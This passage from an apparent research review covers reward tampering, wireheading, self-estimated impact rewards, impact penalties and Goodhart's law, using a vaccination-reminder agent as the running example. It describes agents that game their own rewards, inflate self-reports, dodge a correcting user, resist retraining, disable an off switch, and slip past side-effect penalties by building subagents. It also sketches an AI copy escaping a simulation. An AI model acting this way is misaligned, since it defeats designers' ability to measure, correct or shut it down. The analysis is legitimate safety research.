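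A TI-considering agent may therefore have a reason to preserve its predictive model, though it could also let the model change and adjust the reward function to match. This agent would avoid pressing the button. Suppose it expects to save three people a season for the next ten seasons, and foresees that pressing the button would convince it that it had saved 1,000 people, so it would stop working. Pressing would then mean failing to save 30 people. The same caution could lead it to resist retraining that would improve its forecasts.

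A TI-ignoring agent chooses as if its present predictive model will keep guiding it, so it has no reason to change or protect that model. It won't seek out the button, but it also won't try to avoid a plan that damages the model as a side effect.

Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people inspect the model to decide whether to trust the agent, the agent may have a reason to change the model after all.

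Even without tampering, a belief-based reward encourages the intended task only if the reward function correctly identifies which belief states represent success. If it misclassifies some states as success, the agent can earn reward by reaching them. Everitt and colleagues think correct identification is at least possible in principle, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its predictive model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs.

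They add that learning to predict observations trains a model to represent progress on a task only if some future observation could reveal that progress. This condition is harder to meet for impact, because no observation can reveal what would have happened without the reminders. Learning to predict therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to get the baseline right. The model could get an accurate baseline only indirectly, by understanding causes well enough to predict what happens both when the agent acts and when it doesn't.

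### What an honest updater can gain

A later-belief agent without a button might still try to raise its belief by choosing which evidence to look at. If it updates its beliefs correctly, probability theory limits what it can gain this way.

Suppose the agent has finished a campaign and thinks it 50% likely that the campaign worked. It can order a survey that comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the campaign worked and 0.3 if it didn't. The agent should expect a positive result with probability 0.55, which would raise its belief to about 73%, and a negative result with probability 0.45, which would lower it to about 22%. The average is

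$$0.55 \times 0.727 + 0.45 \times 0.222 = 0.5$$

which is where it started. The same is true of any evidence $e$ about any fixed fact $H$:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = \sum_e P(H, e) = P(H)$$

An agent can't expect evidence to move its belief in a particular direction, because if it did expect that, it should have moved its belief already. So if the reward is a linear function of the belief, the expected gain from a survey is zero, however the agent designs it.

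The rule extends to actions that do change the world. If the agent's later estimate comes from updating its present model on evidence $e$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[I \mid e, a] \,\big|\, a\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[I \mid a]$$

The later-belief agent maximises the left side, and the forecast agent maximises the right side. The two agents make the same choices as long as they update honestly and their rewards are linear. They choose differently about the button because the belief in 1,000 lives doesn't come from evidence.

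Forgetting can also make an agent's estimate diverge from its actual impact. An agent that tries ten comparison years and remembers all ten will discount the most flattering one, because it knows that year was the best of ten. If it can erase the other nine from its memory, it will later mistake the flattering year for a typical one and overestimate its impact.

So can a reward that isn't linear. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for being at least 90% confident that its campaign worked, and nothing otherwise. At 50% it earns nothing, so it has every reason to look for evidence. Let $x$ be its probability of reaching 90%. Its later belief must average 0.5, and the successful cases alone contribute at least $0.9x$, so

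$$x \le \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.556$$

A well-chosen survey reaches this limit. It always comes out positive if the campaign worked, and one time in nine if the campaign failed. The probability of a positive result is $0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 0.556$, and after a positive result the agent's belief is $0.5/0.556$, exactly 90%.

Most of this gain is harmless. With a perfect survey, the agent would already have earned the reward with probability 0.5, and it gets the remaining 0.056 by making the survey just lax enough to pass some failed campaigns. Its confidence is still accurate, since nine out of ten of the campaigns it is 90% confident about did work. But anyone who wanted to know which campaigns worked would have preferred the perfect survey.

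By contrast, an agent that is already above the threshold has a reason not to look. At 92% confidence it has its reward, and a perfect survey would take it away with probability 0.08. More generally, the agent benefits from finding out when its reward rises more and more steeply with belief. If the reward is the square of the belief, for example, an agent at 50% gets 0.25 without looking and 0.5 on average after a perfect survey. When the reward rises less and less steeply, the agent does better by staying ignorant. If the reward is the square root of the belief, the same agent gets about 0.71 without looking and 0.5 on average after the survey.

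### Aiming at impact and aiming at a high evaluation

Turner (2022), in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, gives a reason to ask what exactly the forecast agent is aiming at. Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The two sons act much the same while they are young. As the son who cares about her evaluation grows cleverer, he starts to look for behaviour that she would overrate. He doesn't have to manipulate his real mother, because he can search for flaws in his own mental model of her. Turner calls an agent with this kind of aim a grader-optimizer.

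Another pair of scenarios is closer to the button case. In the first, a man called Bill finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone, and he thinks hard about how to get them back. In the second, Bill wants only to believe that he has acquired real diamonds and doesn't care how he comes to believe it, so he studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself. The second Bill is a later-belief agent and would press the button at once.

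Turner objects to grader-optimization, in which an agent wants the high rating itself, but not to planning in general. Someone who thinks of a few plans, rates them by gut feeling and picks the best is using the rating to get a good result. The forecast agent could treat its forecasts either way. Suppose a misplaced decimal point leads it to forecast that a plan will save three million lives. An agent that wants to save lives would correct the error, while one that wants a high forecast would leave it and look for more plans with errors like it.

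This is why Turner isn't satisfied with the fix that Dewey proposed and Demski described. The son who cares about his mother's evaluation already judges possible futures by his present model of her. He doesn't want to tamper with that model, but he still ends up exploiting it.

Turner argues that what motivates a trained agent may differ from the reward used in training. Rewarding a network for its later beliefs would not necessarily produce an agent that wants to have those beliefs. It could instead reinforce whatever habits happened to precede high rewards.

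Several readers disagreed with Turner, and their objections are directly relevant to the forecast agent. One, "tailcalled", pointed out that caring about hard work doesn't prevent disasters. The well-meaning son might decide that he gets distracted because nobody has operated on his brain to make him more hardworking, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, but thinks the son can overrate a plan by mistake without searching for plans to overrate.

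Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made the most sustained objection. He argued that any method that selects plans strongly will produce bad outcomes if it selects for something slightly different from what people want. An agent that aims at an evaluation may trick the evaluator, and an agent with goals of its own may have learned the wrong ones in training. The mother might, for example, end up with a son who values challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah said Turner had described the first danger without weighing it against the second. Considering only two or three plans doesn't remove the problem either, because something had to generate those plans.

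Turner answered that it is still better to give the agent the goal itself. Even if a designer succeeds in building a good grader and an agent that wants high grades from it, that agent will look for the grader's mistakes, whereas a designer who succeeds in building an agent that cares about diamonds will get diamonds. Turner also argued that the agent's goals need not be perfect, while a grader that badly overrates even one plan is a problem, because the agent is searching for that plan.

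Shah disagreed, arguing that a grader only has to be robust enough that the agent at hand can't exploit its errors. Training can also instil a wrong goal, just as it can reward a wrong result. If people accidentally reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures. And an agent with the right goal still has to decide what counts as a diamond. If it finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities in the stones, its search for efficiency could exploit errors in its own concept of a diamond, much as another agent's search could exploit errors in a grader. Turner replied that the diamond-maker wants to avoid such mistakes, while the grader-optimizer wants to find them.

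Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested that the dispute had conflated two claims. It is nearly a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do, so every planner relies on some internal rating. But a planner's goal can refer either to something in the world, such as diamonds, or to the rating itself, as a hedonist's does. Turner did not disagree. This distinction also matches the two formulas at the start of this section. Both agents calculate with their present model, but one maximises its impact and the other maximises a belief about its impact.

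In a comment on a companion essay, Wei Dai argued that humans don't search through all possible plans, yet they still invent cults and crazy ideologies and fall for them. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does and run into as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had shaped the ideas to win converts, but conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than the essay had assumed.

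Turner's distinction deals with the button, because an agent that sincerely wants to save lives will refuse it. Shah's objection still applies to the baseline. If the agent's model underestimates how many people in wealthy districts would get vaccinated anyway, the agent will send its reminders there, and it will not learn of the mistake from any later observation. An agent that wants to save lives is also hard to tell apart from one that wants a high evaluation, because the two behave identically until they face a plan whose evaluation differs from its impact.

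### The hard problem of wireheading

An agent can judge futures by its present utility function only if it has one. Demski's hard problem of wireheading is what to do when it doesn't. For example, an agent meant to satisfy a person has to learn from that person what would satisfy them, and it may find it easier to change the person. Dewey's agents can be uncertain about their utility function, but Demski doubts that this is enough, because it isn't obvious how to set up the uncertainty so that the agent has no incentive to manipulate the person.

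Demski's example is an AI that tries to do what an ideal human society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't fully simulate such a society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. Suppose the society realizes it is only a thought experiment for guiding decisions in the real world and builds a simulation of that world, including a copy of the AI. If the copy could escape the simulation and take over the deliberation, it could make the society choose values that are easy to satisfy. The AI would then have influenced its own estimate of what it ought to do without changing its utility function. Demski tentatively suggests that the AI should ignore this kind of influence and choose as if its actions affected only the real world.

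In a later comment he divided the delusion box problem in the same way. In the easy version, the agent's model recognises the box for what it is, and Hibbard's model-based utility handles this case. In the hard version, the agent falls for a deception that its model doesn't recognise, such as a misleading baseline. This can happen to any agent because none has a perfect model of the world.

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) addresses the risk that an AI rewarded by humans might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening them. Hibbard proposes that the agent simulate how people would rate an outcome using their values from before an action, and again using their values from after it. Suppose people would have rated the outcome 0.4 before the action and would rate it 0.7 afterwards. The difference of 0.3 measures how far the action changed the people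 rather than the world, so the agent assigns the action a value of zero.

The strictest form of the test rejects an action if it raises people's ratings at any later time. Looser forms use the average change or the trend. This extends Schmidhuber's idea from the agent's own reward function to the people who supply the reward, because the test judges an action by the values they held before it. But the test scores only past actions, and the agent has to generalise from them to those it is considering. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would always generalise correctly, and thought that designers might have to settle for an estimate of the probability. The simulated people also come from the agent's own model, so if the model is wrong about how an action would change them, a manipulative action could pass the test.

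## How a self-made reward differs from an external one

A designer who doesn't trust an agent to compute its own reward can have something else compute it. For example, the reminder agent's reward could come from the clinics' vaccination register or from an auditor. How much this helps depends on how hard it is for the agent to change the number, whether the estimator makes the same mistakes as the agent, whether the number includes information the agent didn't already have, and whether anyone would notice if it were wrong.

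### Cost, shared errors, new information and detection

An agent that receives its own report as its reward can raise that reward from 100 extra vaccinations to 300 by changing one digit. If the reward depends on the register, the agent has to bring in more patients, persuade staff to record bookings as vaccinations, or break into the database, all of which take effort and can fail. The dominance lemma assumes that in every state the agent has an action that earns the top reward without doing the task. With an external reward, that action may not exist, or the agent may never find it.

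Even an honest agent can misjudge its own work if the same errors affect both the work and the check. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and believes every answer. If it checks them with the same reasoning that produced them, it will find no mistakes. An external checker who catches 90% of wrong answers, regardless of what the agent believes, will find about 18.

An agent that estimates its own impact can also miss errors in its baseline. If the reminder agent chose wealthy districts because its baseline for them was too low, it will grade the campaign against the same low baseline and won't detect the mistake. An auditor who takes the baseline from the same flawed source won't detect it either, and a second language model may share the agent's errors if the two learned from similar data.

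An external reward can also give the training algorithm information that the agent doesn't have. Suppose a programming agent can estimate that about 70% of its programs work but can't identify which ones. If it is honest, it grades each one 0.7. These grades are right on average, but an algorithm that compares each grade with the running average learns nothing from them, because the difference is always zero. A test that runs the programs gives 1 to those that work and 0 to the rest, so the working ones score 0.3 above the average and the broken ones 0.7 below it. An agent that can partly distinguish working programs from broken ones would give more useful grades, but they would still be based only on information it already had.

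Someone can notice that a number is wrong only by comparing it with a second number. The register supplies one for the vaccinations but not for the baseline. If the agent's report is the only record, there is no second number for either.

### Corrupting an external reward

A reward can lie outside the agent and still be easy to change. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world of Everitt and colleagues, the agent receives at each time step

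$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\, D_t + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\, K_t$$

where $D_t$ and $K_t$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. The two settings, $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$, can each be +1 or −1. They start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, the reverse of what the designer wants.

The agent can avoid the user, who would correct both settings, and step once on the tile that flips the diamond setting. Both settings are then +1, so with one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the agent receives 2 at every step, while the intended reward is 0. If it had let the user correct the settings and brought in only the diamond, the received and intended rewards would both have been 1. The reward function is part of the environment throughout, but the agent can change it by walking a short distance to a tile.

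Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that interfere with the feedback used to train a reward function, or with the information the function receives. One of their hypothetical agents gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. They also mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms collect more likes by influencing their users' moods. If so, the algorithms can change the people who supply their reward.

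The usual mathematical description of an environment, with its states, actions and rewards, does not distinguish tampering from ordinary work. Everitt and colleagues point out that stepping on a tile counts as tampering only because the designer regards that tile as part of the reward function. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent should leave alone.

Another design uses outside feedback as evidence about the intended reward rather than as the reward itself. In the grid world, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. It has no reason to flip the settings, because they no longer affect what it maximises. Although it computes its own reward, it depends more on outside information than the agent that flips the tile. However, the designer has to specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this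 relation from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer gets the relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

### From a unit test to a self-grade

Self-made and external rewards therefore differ by degree. Four common arrangements for grading an agent's work show the range:

| Who or what sets the reward | Easiest way to raise it without better work | Errors shared with the agent | New information | Chance that someone notices a gap |
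|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit test the agent can't edit | Write code that passes this test and fails elsewhere | Cases that the test's author also overlooked | The result of running the code | Good, if someone runs further tests |
| A human judge who inspects the work | Make the work look better than it is | Flaws that are hard for both to see | Whatever the judge finds | Fair, if a second judge looks |
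| A judge who reads only the agent's account | Write a more flattering account | Most of them | The judge's general knowledge | Low, unless the account is implausible |
| The agent's own grade | Write a higher number | All of them | None | None without an outside check |

Which reward offers more protection against gaming can depend on the details. If the agent has permission to edit a unit test, it can pass by deleting a line, and the test then offers little more protection than a self-grade.

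A simple model makes the scale continuous. Suppose an auditor's estimate is a weighted average of the agent's report, $r$, and the auditor's own evidence, $m$:

$$\hat I = w\,r + (1-w)\,m$$

With $w = 1$, the estimate is the agent's own report, and with $w = 0$, the report has no effect. If the auditor's evidence points to 100 extra vaccinations, the agent reports 300 and $w$ is 0.3, the estimate is $0.3 \times 300 + 0.7 \times 100 = 160$. Each additional vaccination the agent claims raises its reward by 0.3, so it gains by inflating its report as long as it expects to lose less than 0.3 per extra claim. If the agent loses nothing by lying, it gains from inflation at any weight above zero, so reducing the weight works only if lying also carries some expected loss.

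An auditor may also rely on the agent for one part of an impact estimate but not the other. For example, the auditor might take the 900 vaccinations from the register and ignore the agent's count, but accept the agent's baseline of 600 because no other is available. The auditor would then certify an impact of 300 when the true figure is 100, with all of the inflation coming from the agent's baseline.

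### Rewards for estimated influence

Some agents calculate their own reward but can't simply choose the number. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what other agents do. Agent $k$ receives a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and an influence reward:

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\;\big\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\right]$$

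The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s actions, given what $k$ actually did. The second averages those probabilities over every action $k$ might have taken, weighted by how likely $k$ was to take each action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and is zero when they are the same.

Suppose agent $k$ is equally likely to go left or stay put. Its neighbour goes left with probability 0.9 if $k$ does and 0.1 if $k$ stays, so the average is 0.5. When $k$ goes left, its influence is

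$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

If the neighbour's choice didn't depend on $k$, the influence would be zero.

The average serves as a baseline, which the agent's own habits help set. If $k$ goes left only one time in ten, the average falls to 0.18 and going left earns about 1.24. The agent can't exploit this, because staying put then earns almost nothing and the agent's mean reward falls from 0.37 to about 0.15.

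In the basic version, the training system read the other agents' probabilities directly from their networks. In a later version, each agent had its own model of the others, trained to predict their next actions from what it had seen them do. The agent used this model to calculate its own influence reward. Jaques and colleagues gave the reward only when the other agent was in view, because the predictions were more accurate then.

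They tested both versions on two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, a patch stops producing apples if the agents strip it too quickly. The table gives the group's total reward and includes inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalises agents for unequal earnings.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
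| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, calculated from the others' networks | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, calculated from the agent's own model | 392 | 588 |

Agents that calculated their own influence did better than ordinary learners in both games, but beat inequity-averse agents only in Cleanup. Their self-made reward didn't collapse as the grades that language models gave themselves did. The table can't show whether the agent's own model is a better or worse source of reward than the others' networks, because the two versions also differed in which agents could influence which, and when. The figures come from the best settings the researchers found and exclude Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples.

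The reward most likely held up because the agent couldn't set the estimate of its influence directly. It had to act so that its model predicted a large effect on the other agent, and then it saw what the other agent did. If the prediction was wrong, training corrected the model, even when this lowered the reward. This check covers only part of the calculation, because the agent never sees how the other agent would have responded to an action it didn't take. It can learn that only from similar occasions when it did take the action.

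The agent is rewarded for influence, whether or not that influence benefits anyone. In one test, an agent could eat from an unlimited supply of apples or open a box that held another agent captive. Ordinary learners never opened the box, while influence-seeking agents opened it in 88% of runs. Opening the box helped the trapped agent, but the reward formula does not measure whether the other agent is better off. Trapping a free agent could also be rewarded if it changed that agent's behaviour as much. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence one another in uncooperative ways.

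"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that influence is less likely to be harmful when it works through messages, because the listener can ignore a message that doesn't help it. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But those agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that misled its listeners would lose influence over them. That protection might not exist if agents met only once.

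Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, also point out that social influence rewards an effect on others regardless of who benefits. They studied a related quantity called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can affect its own future. When two simulated agents joined by a tendon each maximised their own empowerment, they cooperated if they were about equally strong, but otherwise one came to dominate the other.

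Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measured influence over objects instead of other agents. For an object $j$ and a situation $s$, their causal action influence is

$$C^j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P(S'_j \mid s,a)\;\big\|\;P(S'_j \mid s)\right)\right]$$

where $S'_j$ is the object's state one step later. The formula compares the object's predicted next state under each action with the average over all actions. They chose $\pi$ to make every action equally likely, so the agent's habits don't affect the baseline.

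Seitzer and colleagues considered comparing each action with what would normally have happened without it, but some agents cannot do nothing, and the normal outcome is hard to compute. Their measure therefore scores situations rather than individual actions. A robot arm beside a block has high influence even while it moves away, because a different movement would have pushed the block.

A neural network trained on recorded movements makes the predictions. In a simulated task, a robot arm rewarded only for influence learned to grasp a block, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 attempts. When influence was a bonus on top of the reward for putting the block in the right place, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without the bonus. Too large a bonus outweighed the task, as one would expect, since an arm that holds the block in the air has plenty of influence over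 it without having put it anywhere useful. Deep networks also sometimes fail to learn which actions affect which objects, which makes the reward wrong too.

A third method comes closer to measuring impact as the difference between what happens with an agent and what would have happened without it. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) has each agent estimate the impact of every other agent. It predicts the next state of its surroundings twice, once with the other agent's action and once with that agent removed from the calculation, and takes the squared distance between the two predictions. It then multiplies the other agent's earnings by this impact, on a scale from 0 to 1, and loses reward if the result differs from its own earnings. In Cleanup, groups trained this way earned 20% more than groups trained with social influence,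 and in Harvest they earned 44% more.

Agents here rate each other's impact, not their own, but an agent's ratings still affect its own reward. An agent that has earned 6 while its neighbour has earned 10 loses nothing if it rates the neighbour's impact at 0.6, and loses reward at any other rating. As with social influence, it can't set the rating directly. But training checks only the prediction that includes every agent against what happened, never the prediction with one agent removed. The squared distance also gives an agent that fouls the river as much credit as one that cleans it, if they change the state equally.

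### Penalties for estimated side effects

An agent can also estimate its own impact so that it can keep that impact small. In attainable utility preservation, the designer starts with an incomplete goal, such as crossing a room, that leaves out everything the agent shouldn't break on the way. As Turner, who later criticised grader-optimization, explained to the podcast AXRP (2021), the method then subtracts a penalty for changing what the agent is able to achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward as

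$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the main task, and each $i$ is an auxiliary goal that the agent isn't meant to pursue. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

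Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could earn 10 for either if it did nothing now. Breaking a vase would reduce these to 6 and 9. The penalty before weighting is $(4+1)/20 = 0.25$, so with $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the experiments, breaking the vase lowers the agent's reward by about 0.17.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking something valuable tends to interfere with many goals at once, so a few random goals can stand in for the one the designer forgot. Five were enough in one set of tests. One was enough in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), which used much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules.

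The agent learns the values $Q_i$ itself, so the penalty is also an estimate of its own impact. An agent whose reward rises with estimated impact gains when the estimate is too high, but this agent gains when it is too low, which happens when its side effects aren't measured by its auxiliary goals.

The choice of baseline can also produce strange behaviour. In one test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the intact vase kept counting as a side effect, so the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. In another test, which used the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone. Turner and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for one step.

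Comparing an action with waiting one step can miss delayed effects. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off unless it disables the off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference before scaling is only 1, even though disabling the switch replaces a shutdown with an indefinite future worth 250. A version of the method that used only this one-step comparison disabled the switch. A version that used a perfect model of the environment to compare what would follow over nine steps passed this test and the other four.

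In *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could get powerful, Stuart Armstrong describes a more general way around the penalty. The penalty measures what the original agent could achieve, so that agent can build a subagent and let it gain the power instead. During construction, the original agent can ensure that its own abilities are the same whether it continues building or pauses. Afterwards, it does nothing, so its penalty is $Q_i(s,\varnothing) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) = 0$. The subagent has no penalty and pursues the main goal without restraint.

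Turner responded by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's main goal and penalising only increases in its ability to achieve that goal. The reasoning was that an agent seeks power to pursue its own goal, so any gain in that power should raise the measure. But the subagent can cripple the original agent, which keeps the agent's measured ability low, and pursue the goal itself. Armstrong argued that the underlying problem arises whenever an agent can restrict its own future actions, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Turner largely agreed, and thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution.

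Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, objected that the revised penalty also missed ordinary harm. An AI that designs viruses in a laboratory would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape if the escape didn't help it design more viruses.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method: it has to compute the values $Q_i$, it gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it gives no guarantee about how often bad outcomes will occur. The new version accepts other scoring functions in place of $Q_i$ and adjusts $\lambda$ as the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The system needs to know which outcomes were undesirable to make that adjustment, so the guarantee can't cover undetected harm.

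## Which forms of Goodhart's law apply

An honest agent, a dishonest agent and a careful outside auditor can all overestimate the impact of the same campaign for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law separate these reasons. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal but can act only on a metric. Here the goal is the true impact $I$, the metric is the impact estimate $\hat I$, and the regulator is whoever acts on the estimate, such as a designer who uses it as a reward or an agent that uses it to choose between plans.

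- Regressional: by selecting for a high metric, the regulator also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal.
- Extremal: selection leads to unusual conditions, where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the relationship.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals that differ from the regulator's, breaks the relationship.

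Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation increases. A system that works well under light optimisation may therefore not yet have been exposed to the worse variants.

### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose the reminder agent can run one of 100 campaigns, whose true impacts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent forecasts each campaign's impact honestly, with an independent error drawn from the same distribution, so each forecast is as likely to be too high as too low.

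The forecasts have a variance of $1 + 1 = 2$, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest forecast averages $1.41 \times 2.51 \approx 3.55$. True impact and error have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of the highest forecast. The chosen campaign's true impact therefore averages about 1.77, and its forecast overstates that impact by about 1.77 on average.

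The agent picked the campaign that looked best, and a campaign is more likely to look best if the error happened to favour it. This is regressional Goodhart, also known as the optimizer's curse, and it happened here without anyone lying or making a systematic mistake. With more options, the winning forecast overstates the campaign's impact by more, though the true impact of the chosen campaign still rises. With 10 campaigns, the best forecast averages 2.18 and that campaign's true impact averages 1.09. With 10,000, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72.

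An agent that knows how noisy its forecasts are can correct for this. If the true impacts have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_I^2$, and the errors average zero with variance $\sigma_X^2$, then for normal distributions

$$\mathbb{E}[I \mid \hat I] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_X^2}\,(\hat I-\mu)$$

In the example the fraction is one half, so the agent should expect 1.77 from a campaign with a forecast of 3.55. The correction removes the disappointment but doesn't change which campaign the agent chooses, because it shrinks every forecast by the same proportion.

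When some forecasts are noisier than others, the correction can also improve the choice. A familiar campaign with a forecast of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected impact of $2/1.25 = 1.6$. An untried one with a forecast of 3 and an error variance of 4 has an expected impact of $3/5 = 0.6$. Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme case, in which every forecast is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An agent that trusts these forecasts will choose among the 50 or so campaigns it overrated, and the best of those has a true impact of about 2.2. A Bayesian agent can nearly always tell which forecasts are too high and which are too low, so it can compare all 100 campaigns and choose one with a true impact of about 2.5.

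According to Demski and Garrabrant, the correction is often too hard to calculate, and its answer is trustworthy only if the agent's prior assumptions include the way the world really is. If the agent in the 100-campaign example believes its error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1, it will shrink its estimate from 3.55 to 2.84, which is still 1.07 too high. This mistake is hard to discover when estimating impact, because the agent never observes what would have happened without its campaign. A second, independent estimate of the chosen campaign would also remove the selection bias.

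A forecast agent has a further problem, because the correction would cut its reward from 3.55 to 1.77. If training can change how the agent forecasts, it will favour uncorrected forecasts.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on an earlier version of the four variants, argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law at all. If taller basketball players are better on average at every height, height is as good a measure among the very tall as among other players. Similarly, the campaign with the highest forecast is still the best one to choose. This objection is fair when the estimate only ranks options, but weaker when the estimate sets the reward, because the agent then receives 3.55 for an impact of 1.77.

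### Beyond familiar conditions

Extremal Goodhart can happen because the estimator's model is too simple. Suppose sending each patient $n$ reminders brings in $10n - n^2$ extra vaccinations per 100 patients, since repeated messages start to annoy people. The agent has only sent one reminder per patient, which brought in 9, and it assumes that every further reminder will bring in 9 more. It forecasts 18 for two reminders when the true figure is 16, an error small enough to be mistaken for noise. But it forecasts 90 for ten reminders, when the true figure is 0. An agent that maximises its forecast will send as many reminders as it can.

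It can also happen because the world changes beyond some point. Suppose the clinics have 1,000 doses. The agent's model may be exactly right until the doses run out, but after that, further reminders bring more people to the clinics without getting any more of them vaccinated. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "change in regime", and they call the simpler model's failure "model insufficiency".

In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, used a flawed estimate of the goal to compare 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The estimate understated how far past recommendations would shift the user's preferences, but it looked good in advance because its correlation with the goal was 0.8. The version with the highest estimate, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have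 scored 56,539.

Quantilization can limit such failures by optimising less. The agent starts from a distribution of plans that someone trusts, keeps the top fraction $f$ by estimated value, and picks from these at random. If the average error over the trusted plans is at most $c$, the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$, because in the worst case all the error is in the plans the agent kept. With an average error of 2 vaccinations, an agent that picks from the top tenth will overestimate by at most 20 on average, and one that picks from the top hundredth by at most 200. Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution and the value of $c$ would come from. This question is even harder to answer for impact, since somebody has to know the average error in the baselines.

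### Thin and heavy tails

The harm from selection depends heavily on how often the estimator makes very large errors. The estimate is $\hat I = I + X$, where $X$ is the inflation. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, and a thin tail otherwise.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why the heaviness of the tails matters. Under a normal distribution, a value that is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. Because extreme values are so rare, a very high estimate usually combines a fairly high impact with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, a very high estimate usually comes from one extreme value, which is nearly always the error if errors have the heavier tail.

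Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved both halves of this for errors that are independent of the true value. Suppose the agent accepts only plans with an estimate above some bar $t$. If the errors have sufficiently thin tails and the true impact has no upper limit, the average impact of the accepted plans grows without limit as $t$ rises. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the impacts, then

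$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[I \mid I+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[I]$$

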